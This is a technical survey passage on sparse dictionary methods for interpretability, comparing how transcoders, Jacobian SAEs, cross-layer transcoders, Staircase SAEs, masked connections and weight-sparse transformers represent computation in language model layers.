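A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs and still misrepresent how the layer computes them. In the small example, another transcoder could use the latents $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Their sum is also the larger of the two inputs whenever neither is negative, so on such data any reconstruction loss is the same for this transcoder and the one that copies the neurons. Their outputs can differ only when an input is negative. For $x = (-1, -3)$, the original layer outputs 0 and the second transcoder outputs 2.

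Limiting the number of active latents to enforce sparsity would favour the unfaithful transcoder if $x_2$ is usually the larger input. On the token with $x = (1, 3)$, for example, the unfaithful transcoder has one active latent and the faithful one has two.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) showed that training can produce such a mismatch. The layer computes the absolute value of each input with two neurons, $|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point $p$, with a 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now also learned a latent that detects $p$ and writes all three outputs, although the original layer doesn't treat $p$ specially. Training favours this latent because $p$ then needs one active latent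 instead of three.

For example, the latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, writing to all three outputs, equals 1 at $p$ and gives the correct answer there. But if $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the real outputs are (0.9, 1, 1) and the latent produces (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobians at $p$ show the difference:

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

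Olah therefore proposed Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for the difference between the two:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing whole Jacobians for a real layer would take a great deal of compute, but multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector and comparing the products gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the three inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

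Jacobian matching and the JSAE penalty use the same kind of derivative for different purposes. Matching pushes the transcoder's Jacobian towards the real layer's, whether that is dense or sparse, while the JSAE penalty pushes every entry towards zero. In the example, both would steer training away from the memorising latent, since its absolute entries sum to 9 rather than 3, but only because the true Jacobian is sparse. If the real layer mixed all three inputs, an L1 penalty on the transcoder's Jacobian would push it away from the real layer's.

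A JSAE doesn't need a matching term, because its Jacobian already contains the real layer's weights and neuron slopes. Training with the penalty can produce features that give a misleading picture of the computation, but it leaves the layer's neurons unchanged.

Matching the Jacobian doesn't guarantee the right mechanism either. The two transcoders for the larger of two inputs have the same outputs throughout the region where the data lie, so they have the same Jacobians there, and the penalty would be zero for both. Olah adds that a perfect match may not be desirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, activating it should produce one large singular value in the Jacobian and nine small ones, and a good transcoder should ignore the small ones.

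### Tests on trained transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobians of real transcoders with those of the MLP layers they replace. On Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3. At that similarity, the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian would account for about 9% of the squared norm of the MLP's Jacobian.

Almost all of this agreement came from latents that copy a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski classify a latent as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Neuron features alone reached the same 0.3, while all the other latents reached about 0.05. Neuron features made up a minority of the dictionary but often more than half of all activations in late layers.

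The other latents also depended more on the random start of training. In a dictionary of a million latents, only about 22,000 reappeared after retraining from a different start. For comparison, the original layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately.

The remaining latents can still be useful. For common two-word phrases, 75.6% of the best-matching transcoder latents were most active on the right phrase, compared with almost none of the best-matching neurons. A similarity of 0.3 is also less of a problem if Olah is right that a good transcoder should ignore part of the Jacobian. But in late layers, keeping only the layer's own strongest neurons and setting the rest to zero matched or exceeded the transcoder's similarity, so the learned latents added little on this measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small changes, not how well transcoders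 predict the effects of larger interventions.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders were much better replacements for MLP layers than the layers' strongest neurons alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this, but when they trained one linear map to correct the neurons' combined output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite larger reconstruction errors. This gives some support to methods such as JSAEs that keep the original neurons, but the experiment did not test whether a JSAE's dictionaries are the right ones.

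CLTs have an additional way to misrepresent a model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit, CLTs can rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step computations. The form of Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty helps to explain why. For latent $i$, it is proportional to

$$\tanh\!\big(c\,\|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i\big)$$

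where $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}$ joins all the latent's decoder vectors end to end. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a combined length of only 2, so a latent that writes to four layers costs at most twice as much as one that writes to a single layer. Four separate latents with the same activation would cost four times as much. It can therefore be cheaper for an early latent to write the final result directly than for later latents to compute it from intermediate results.

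The Copenhagen prompt may be an example of this. The per-layer graph also included a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthened each other, which the shorter CLT graph omitted. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT graph is unfaithful if the real model contains this chain.

### Could a benchmark compare them?

Farnik and colleagues did not test JSAEs against transcoders. They argue that the two methods are used to answer fundamentally different questions, so a meaningful quantitative comparison would require extensive work on automatic methods for evaluating explanations of MLP circuits.

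The nodes of the two methods can be compared. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 transcoder latents and 50 latents from an SAE on the MLP input, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. The latents came from layer 15 of Pythia-410m, which Farnik and colleagues also used, so they could have run the same test on JSAE latents.

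*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder's decoder vectors were on average 52.6% more similar to the true vectors than were the decoder vectors of an SAE trained on the MLP output. This test would tend to favour transcoders over JSAEs too, because the true computation has the form of a transcoder. The test also evaluates only the nodes, not the connections between them.

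An ablation benchmark such as SCALAR, which cuts connections and measures how the model's predictions change, would also evaluate the connections. Both methods could start from the same dictionary of input latents. The benchmark would then cut connections from those latents to the JSAE's output latents and to the transcoder's hidden latents.

Farnik and colleagues are right that counting connections would not be a fair test, because thousands of the real layer's neurons can contribute to a single JSAE connection, whereas a transcoder connection is just a dot product. In the small example, the JSAE needs one connection on the second token and the transcoder needs three, but the transcoder's connections include the comparison that determines the output.

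A fairer comparison would test how well each method predicts the effects of interventions. One could lower one or several input latents, run the real MLP layer again, and record the change in its output vector. The JSAE would predict this change by multiplying the changes in the input latents by the Jacobian and decoding the result. The transcoder would predict it by recomputing its latents on the changed input. Both predictions are vectors in the same space as the real change, so the same error measure would work for both, and one could plot the error against the number of connections or active latents that each method uses.

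JSAEs wouldn't necessarily win, even though they keep the original neurons. In terms of activation vectors, the derivative that a JSAE implies is

$$\mathbf{W}_y^{\text{dec(active)}}\,\mathbf{J}^{(\text{active})}\,\mathbf{W}_x^{\text{enc(active)}}$$

With $k = 32$, this matrix is limited to 32 directions, like a transcoder with 32 active latents, so its cosine similarity to the real Jacobian could also be well below 1. Measuring that similarity would take little compute, and the result could be compared with the 0.3 for transcoders if both came from the same layer. No published study seems to have measured it.

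## Sparse connections beyond a single MLP layer

A graph of a whole model needs sparse connections through attention, normalisation and the residual stream, as well as through the MLP layers that JSAEs cover. The Jacobian is harder to compute in some of these places, and in others a small Jacobian is not clearly the right goal. Most researchers who have tried to go further have therefore used methods other than a Jacobian penalty.

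### The size of the Jacobian in each module

A module that takes in $s$ tokens with $d$ numbers each could in principle have $s^2d^2$ derivatives, one for every pair of an input and an output number. Fillingham and colleagues list three properties that reduce this. A linear module has the same derivatives on every token. An elementwise module has derivatives only on the diagonal. A module that processes each token separately has none between tokens. For GPT-2 Small, with 1,024 tokens, 768 dimensions and four bytes per number, the sizes are:

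| Module | Linear | Elementwise | Token by token | Numbers to store | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matrix | yes | no | yes | $d^2$ | 2.4 MB |
| Activation function | no | yes | yes | $sd$ | 3.1 MB |
| LayerNorm | no | no | yes | $sd^2$ | 2.4 GB |
| Self-attention | no | no | no | $s^2d^2$ | 2.5 TB |

(The paper prints 768 MB for LayerNorm, but its figure for attention implies four bytes per number, which gives 2.4 GB.)

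An MLP layer consists only of weight matrices and an activation function, so its closed form is short. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so each output entry depends on all the input entries. A JSAE on an MLP layer avoids LayerNorm because its input SAE reads the vector after normalisation, but a pair of SAEs on the residual stream has LayerNorm between them.

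Fillingham and colleagues consider the LayerNorm Jacobian too large to evaluate in a training loop. That is true of the whole matrix, but the penalty only needs its product with the $k$ active decoder vectors. For a decoder vector $\mathbf{v}$, differentiating LayerNorm gives

$$J_{\text{LN}}\,\mathbf{v} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\gamma}}{\sigma} \odot \Big(\mathbf{v} - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{v}) - \frac{\hat{\mathbf{n}}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{d}\,\hat{\mathbf{n}}\Big)$$

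where $\hat{\mathbf{n}}$ is the normalised activation, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is LayerNorm's learned scale. This takes one mean and one dot product per decoder vector, and nothing of size $d^2$. LayerNorm is therefore more of an inconvenience than a barrier.

Attention is a harder case. With $k = 32$, TopK leaves at most 1,024 derivatives for each pair of tokens, but a sequence of 1,024 tokens has 524,800 pairs in which one token can attend to the other, counting each token paired with itself. That makes about 540 million derivatives per sequence, roughly 500 times as many as for an MLP layer. Penalizing only a random sample of token pairs might be feasible.

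*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes a way to calculate the Jacobian of a whole transformer block that takes less compute. The method treats one token position at a time and holds the keys and values of all earlier positions fixed. For SAEs with 16,384 latents around a block of Pythia-70m, this gives one small matrix of derivatives per token, as in an MLP layer. But it leaves out the influence that earlier tokens have through attention.

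### Gated MLP layers

Llama and many other recent models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two functions of the input. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the formula for a common version called SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}) \odot \mathbf{u}\big), \qquad \mathbf{g} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{x}, \quad \mathbf{u} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}\mathbf{x}$$

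SiLU is a smooth function similar to GELU. By the product rule, the active block of the Jacobian between latents is

$$\mathbf{W}_y^{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}\Big[\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}'(\mathbf{g}) \odot \mathbf{u}\big)\mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}} + \mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g})\big)\mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}\Big]\mathbf{W}_x^{\text{dec}}$$

This needs only a few more matrix multiplications than before, so compute is not an obstacle. It is less clear whether the connections would be close to linear. Where SiLU is nearly linear, a neuron's output is roughly the product of $g$ and $u$, which is quadratic in any latent that affects both. The evidence for linearity comes from Pythia's GELU layers and may not apply here.

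Nobody seems to have published a JSAE trained across a gated MLP layer or an attention layer.

### An MLP layer with its skip connection

The extension that Fillingham and colleagues did derive covers an MLP layer together with the skip connection around it. They fine-tuned their small model to use DynamicTanh in place of LayerNorm. This function, $h(\mathbf{x}) = \boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \tanh(\boldsymbol{\alpha} \odot \mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\beta}$, acts on each entry separately, so its Jacobian is diagonal. The block computes $\mathbf{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(h(\mathbf{x}))$, and the Jacobian between the active latents is

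$$\mathbf{J} = \mathbf{W}_y^{\text{enc}}\big(\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{W}_2\,\nabla\phi\,\mathbf{W}_1\,\nabla h\big)\mathbf{W}_x^{\text{dec}}$$

where $\nabla\phi$ and $\nabla h$ are diagonal matrices containing the slopes of the two functions. The identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ comes from the skip connection. It contributes $\mathbf{W}_y^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{W}_x^{\text{dec}}$, the dot products between encoder and decoder vectors, which are the same on every token.

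The skip connection makes the penalty less suitable. Suppose the MLP layer adds nothing on some token and the two dictionaries match perfectly. With 32 active latents, the Jacobian is then an identity matrix whose entries sum to 32. This is the fewest connections that can preserve all 32 features, but the penalty still pushes each diagonal entry towards zero. Training can then lower the penalty by shrinking the output latents or by leaving features out of the dictionary.

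The skip connection and the MLP layer can also cancel each other in a Jacobian entry, as two neurons can within a layer. The graph then shows no edge, although the layer has changed the feature. Penalising only the MLP term would avoid both problems, but the loss would no longer push the two dictionaries to match on the features that pass straight through.

Fillingham and colleagues write that they used the formula to train JSAEs over these blocks, but their results for the block compare only ordinary TopK SAEs with their own alternative, Staircase SAEs. Their abstract also states that JSAEs cannot train effectively across whole transformer blocks. This may be right, but the paper supports it with an argument about memory rather than scores from a failed training run.

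### Staircase SAEs

Much of the residual stream's content passes from one layer to the next unchanged. Staircase SAEs let later layers use the latents of earlier ones, so neighbouring dictionaries are less likely to differ in how they split features that persist across layers.

All the SAEs share one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix, which are divided into chunks of $n$ latents. The first SAE uses the first chunk, the second uses the first two, and so on. In the small model, $n$ is 512 and there are five positions on the residual stream between blocks, so the dictionaries have between 512 and 2,560 latents. Each SAE has its own biases, so a large negative encoder bias can switch off an unneeded latent in one SAE without affecting the others. Together, the five SAEs have only about 1.5% more parameters than five separate SAEs with 512 latents each, but they take more computation because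 they encode 15 chunks instead of five.

Although the loss does not penalise connections, 55–75% of the active latents in a given layer came from earlier chunks. Fillingham and colleagues also tried a version in which a layer could use earlier chunks but not change their weights. This version reused almost no latents and reconstructed worse than separate SAEs, so shared latents seem to be useful only when every layer that uses them also helps train them.

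The published improvements use the relative SCALAR score, which divides the area under the ablation curve by the number of possible connections. They are 59.67% for MLP blocks and 63.15% for transformer blocks in the small model, and 38.7% for MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small. The mistake with units that affects the JSAE total also affects both totals for the small model. With the units converted, the results are:

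| Location | Published relative gain | Corrected relative gain | Corrected change in absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks, small model | 59.67% | 52% | 3% better |
| Transformer blocks, small model | 63.15% | 72% | 64% worse |
| MLP blocks, GPT-2 Small | 38.7% | 38.7% | 23% worse |

Nearly all of the relative gain comes from dividing by the number of possible connections. A Staircase pair around an MLP block has twice as many possible connections as an ordinary pair, so its relative score would be 50% lower even if the two curves were identical. In GPT-2 Small, the absolute score got worse, and the relative score improved only because of the division. Fillingham and colleagues argue that the relative score compares dictionaries of different sizes more fairly, but they warn that adding inactive features can artificially improve it.

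The curves' limited range adds to the problem. In the small model, both curves stop at 262,144 connections, which is every connection between two ordinary SAEs but only 5% of the possible connections between the Staircase SAEs on either side of the last transformer block. For the Staircase SAEs, the relative score divides the area under this first 5% of the curve by the length of the whole curve. A true average would also include the area under the other 95%.

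This helps explain why the absolute score worsens across transformer blocks. When the ordinary pair has all its connections back, at the right-hand end of the curve, most of the Staircase pair's possible connections are still missing. Across the four blocks, the Staircase pairs have 2, 6, 12 and 20 times as many possible connections as the ordinary pairs. Their absolute scores are 7% better in the first block, then 65%, 107% and 126% worse in the next three. The absolute score is still the fairer measure for someone who wants a small graph, because it compares the two designs at the same number of connections.

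The GPT-2 test is even weaker. It used three prompts and kept at most a million connections, out of 604 million for the ordinary SAEs. If the area covers only that range, the average KL divergence is between 6 and 10 nats. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8 nats. The test therefore compares graphs that are all too small to reproduce the model's predictions.

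Staircase SAEs seem to leave the features readable. Human judges compared 1,000 Staircase features from GPT-2 Small with 1,000 ordinary SAE features from the same model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the ordinary feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

### A hard mask on the connections

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, by Jacob Drori, uses a learned mask to remove connections between latents entirely. Two latents are connected either on every token or on none. Training the mask therefore optimizes directly for sparsity across all tokens, which the JSAE penalty does not do.

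Each layer has a CLT for its MLP layer and an SAE for its attention output. In simplified form, the virtual weights from an upstream dictionary $u$ to a downstream dictionary $d$ are $\mathbf{V}_{ud} = \mathbf{W}_d^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{W}_u^{\text{dec}}$. Drori multiplies each of them by an entry of a mask $\mathbf{M}_{ud}$ that contains only zeros and ones. Leaving out the biases, the latents of dictionary $d$ are

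$$\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_d = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u}\,(\mathbf{M}_{ud} \odot \mathbf{V}_{ud})\,\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_u\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The calculation starts at the first layer and uses the results for each layer to compute the next, so the dictionaries form an almost complete replacement model. They still take the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales from the original model. Every latent also receives an unmasked contribution from the token embeddings, which the connection counts leave out.

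Gradient descent can't directly train a value that must be 0 or 1, so Drori gives each connection a trainable number, passes it through a sigmoid, and rounds the result to 0 or 1 in the forward pass. The backward pass uses the sigmoid's gradient as if there were no rounding, which is called a straight-through estimator.

Each training step also runs the dictionaries in the ordinary way, on the original model's activations and without a mask. The loss has four terms:

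- the reconstruction error of the ordinary run
- the reconstruction error of the masked run
- a faithfulness term, which ties the masked run to the ordinary one
- a penalty on the number of connections left in the mask

Training on the masked run alone would probably be unstable, because errors in early layers would corrupt the input to every later layer. It could also produce a model that reaches the right activations through different computations from the original model's. The ordinary run limits this divergence because each dictionary has a single hidden layer and receives real activations.

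Drori trained this system on all six layers of Pythia-70m with 200 million tokens. As expected, the error fell as the number of connections rose. But even with no mask, it stayed above the error of separately trained dictionaries, because errors accumulate when each layer receives the previous layers' reconstructions instead of real activations. Many latents also died in training. The ordinary run had about as many dead latents as standard dictionaries, which suggests a basic problem with the training set-up, and the masked run had even more.

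In a run with a median of about 100 connections per latent, Drori examined the first three live latents in each of four dictionaries. Many connections made sense. For example, a latent for companies and countries in news articles had inputs for country names, news outlet names and words like "business". Others did not, such as one from a latent active after words like "digital" and "visual" to a latent active after the letter "y".

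One latent for capitalised words after "of" has 169 upstream connections, most of them from latents for "of" in different contexts. A single latent for "of" would have been enough, and the mask penalty should have favoured it because 168 fewer connections would lower the loss. The dictionaries still split the feature, so penalising connections is not enough to prevent splitting, at least at this strength. Drori suggests using Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size and split features less.

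Memory limits the method to small models. With $F$ latents per dictionary and $L$ layers, the masks have on the order of $F^2L^2$ entries. For a 70-million-parameter model with six layers and two dictionaries of 4,096 latents per layer, that is around a billion entries. One proposed solution is to consider only about 1,000 candidate connections per latent, chosen from latents that are often active together. Another is to compute virtual weights only between latents that are active on the token, which is also how JSAEs keep computation manageable. The ordinary run would then determine which latents could be active in the masked run.

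Drori calls the results ambiguous and expects clear benefits only for latents with fewer than about 20 connections. The post doesn't compare the masked connections with the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, which is the obvious test of whether the mask helps. In the comments, another researcher describes a similar project that would have penalised gradients between features throughout a model, much like a JSAE for the whole network. The project was abandoned partly because of the expected compute.

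### Training features to predict the next layer's features

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the dictionaries of neighbouring layers to agree. Each layer has a transcoder that reads the residual stream and predicts its value one whole transformer layer later, attention included. Training has two phases:

1. The transcoders learn to predict the next layer's activation vector with 64 active latents. The last one learns to predict the model's output probabilities.
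2. The limit falls to 32 active latents, and training proceeds backwards from the last layer. Each transcoder's prediction goes through the next layer's encoder, which stays fixed, and the loss is the squared difference between the resulting latents and the latents for the real activation.

To measure how the layers connect, Kaneko and colleagues compute the virtual weights from each latent to all the latents in the next layer, then calculate the five largest weights' share of the total absolute weight. In GPT-2 Large, this share was 0.545 with their method, compared with 0.272 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.374 for crosscoders, the best of the alternatives. The results were similar in the other seven models, including Gemma-2-2B. A control with the same amount of training, but with the next activation vector as its target in both phases, reached only 0.314, so most of the increase comes from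 the new target.

This measures concentration, which differs from connection sparsity. It covers only a latent's outgoing weights, so a downstream latent could still depend on thousands of others. It also doesn't account for which latents are active together. The ablation experiments don't test whether the remaining 45% of the weight matters, because they remove whole latents and never individual connections.

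High concentration does not necessarily mean that one layer's latents predict the next layer's well, as one of the paper's controls shows. When Kaneko and colleagues trained a direct map from one layer's latents to the next, the share rose to 0.766 on average over the eight models. But the latent scores in one layer predicted those in the next no better than if the transcoder had copied the residual stream ($R^2$ of 0.309 against 0.323). The full method reached 0.587.

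The shares are also surprisingly high for such large dictionaries. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 dimensions, and the dictionaries have 20,480 latents per layer. Two random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.022, so the overlaps of one decoder vector with 20,475 unrelated encoder vectors of length 1 would add up to about 450. Five perfect matches would add only 5, or about 1% of the total. A share of 0.545, or even the 0.272 for ordinary SAEs, would therefore need another explanation, such as a few encoder vectors much longer than the rest. The paper doesn't report these lengths.

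The results that don't depend on this measure are more useful. Replacing one layer's activation with the prediction changed the output by an average KL divergence of 0.048, compared with 0.052 for SAEs trained on the model's output. In a test on 50 latents per method, one language model described each latent and another judged whether it had the same meaning as its strongest successor. It did in 72% of cases, compared with 48% for the SAEs trained on the output. So the method seems good at following a feature from layer to layer, although it hasn't been shown that a graph with few connections is enough.

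### Models with sparse weights

In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, the sparse connections are the model's own weights, so no dictionary is needed to find them. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. The fraction they keep falls gradually during training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allow only one in four activations to be nonzero.

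The resulting circuits can be small enough to describe completely. One model uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP layer detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head in a later layer copies the type to the end of the string. The main components of this circuit have 41 edges in total, so it might be possible to work out their role in other tasks too. The main components of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 edges, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues doubt that one could trace this circuit without knowing the task.

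The bracket circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, which led to the prediction that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list incorrectly. The sparse model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Graphs from JSAEs and masked CLTs have not yet revealed a previously unknown failure of the original model in this way.

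*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually. This was not true of the dense controls, which included Pythia-70m.

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they do not expect the method to reach the most capable models.

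One way to explain an existing dense model is to train a sparse model next to it, with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer that translates between the two models' activations. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on the colon after `while True`, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the sparse model could reproduce the dense model's activations by a different mechanism, as a transcoder can.

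### Fidelity, cost and scale

| | Soft penalty (JSAE) | Hard mask (Drori) | Shared features (Staircase) | Sparse weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes sparse | Derivatives on each token | Virtual weights on all tokens | Nothing directly, but layers reuse latents | The model's own weights |
| Relation to the original model | Keeps the original MLP layer between two reconstructions | Replaces everything except attention patterns and normalisation | Keeps the original block between two reconstructions | A different model, linked to the original only by bridges |
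| Added cost | About 10% more training time than two SAEs | Memory that grows with the square of the dictionary size | Few extra parameters, but wider dictionaries | 100–1,000 times the compute of a dense model |
| Largest test | Pythia-410m, one MLP layer at a time | Pythia-70m, all six layers | GPT-2 Small | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |

Methods that enforce sparsity more strictly tend to move further from the model they should explain. A mask removes weak connections exactly, but it involves a replacement model whose errors grow from layer to layer. Sparse weights give the clearest graphs, but these graphs describe a different model from the one to be explained.

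The soft penalty and shared features seem the most natural methods to combine for explaining an existing model beyond one MLP layer. Shared latents could represent the features that pass along the skip connection, so the penalty would only need to cover what the MLP layer adds. This would avoid penalising features for passing through unchanged, and both methods take fairly little compute. The combination appears to be untested, and attention would still need another method.
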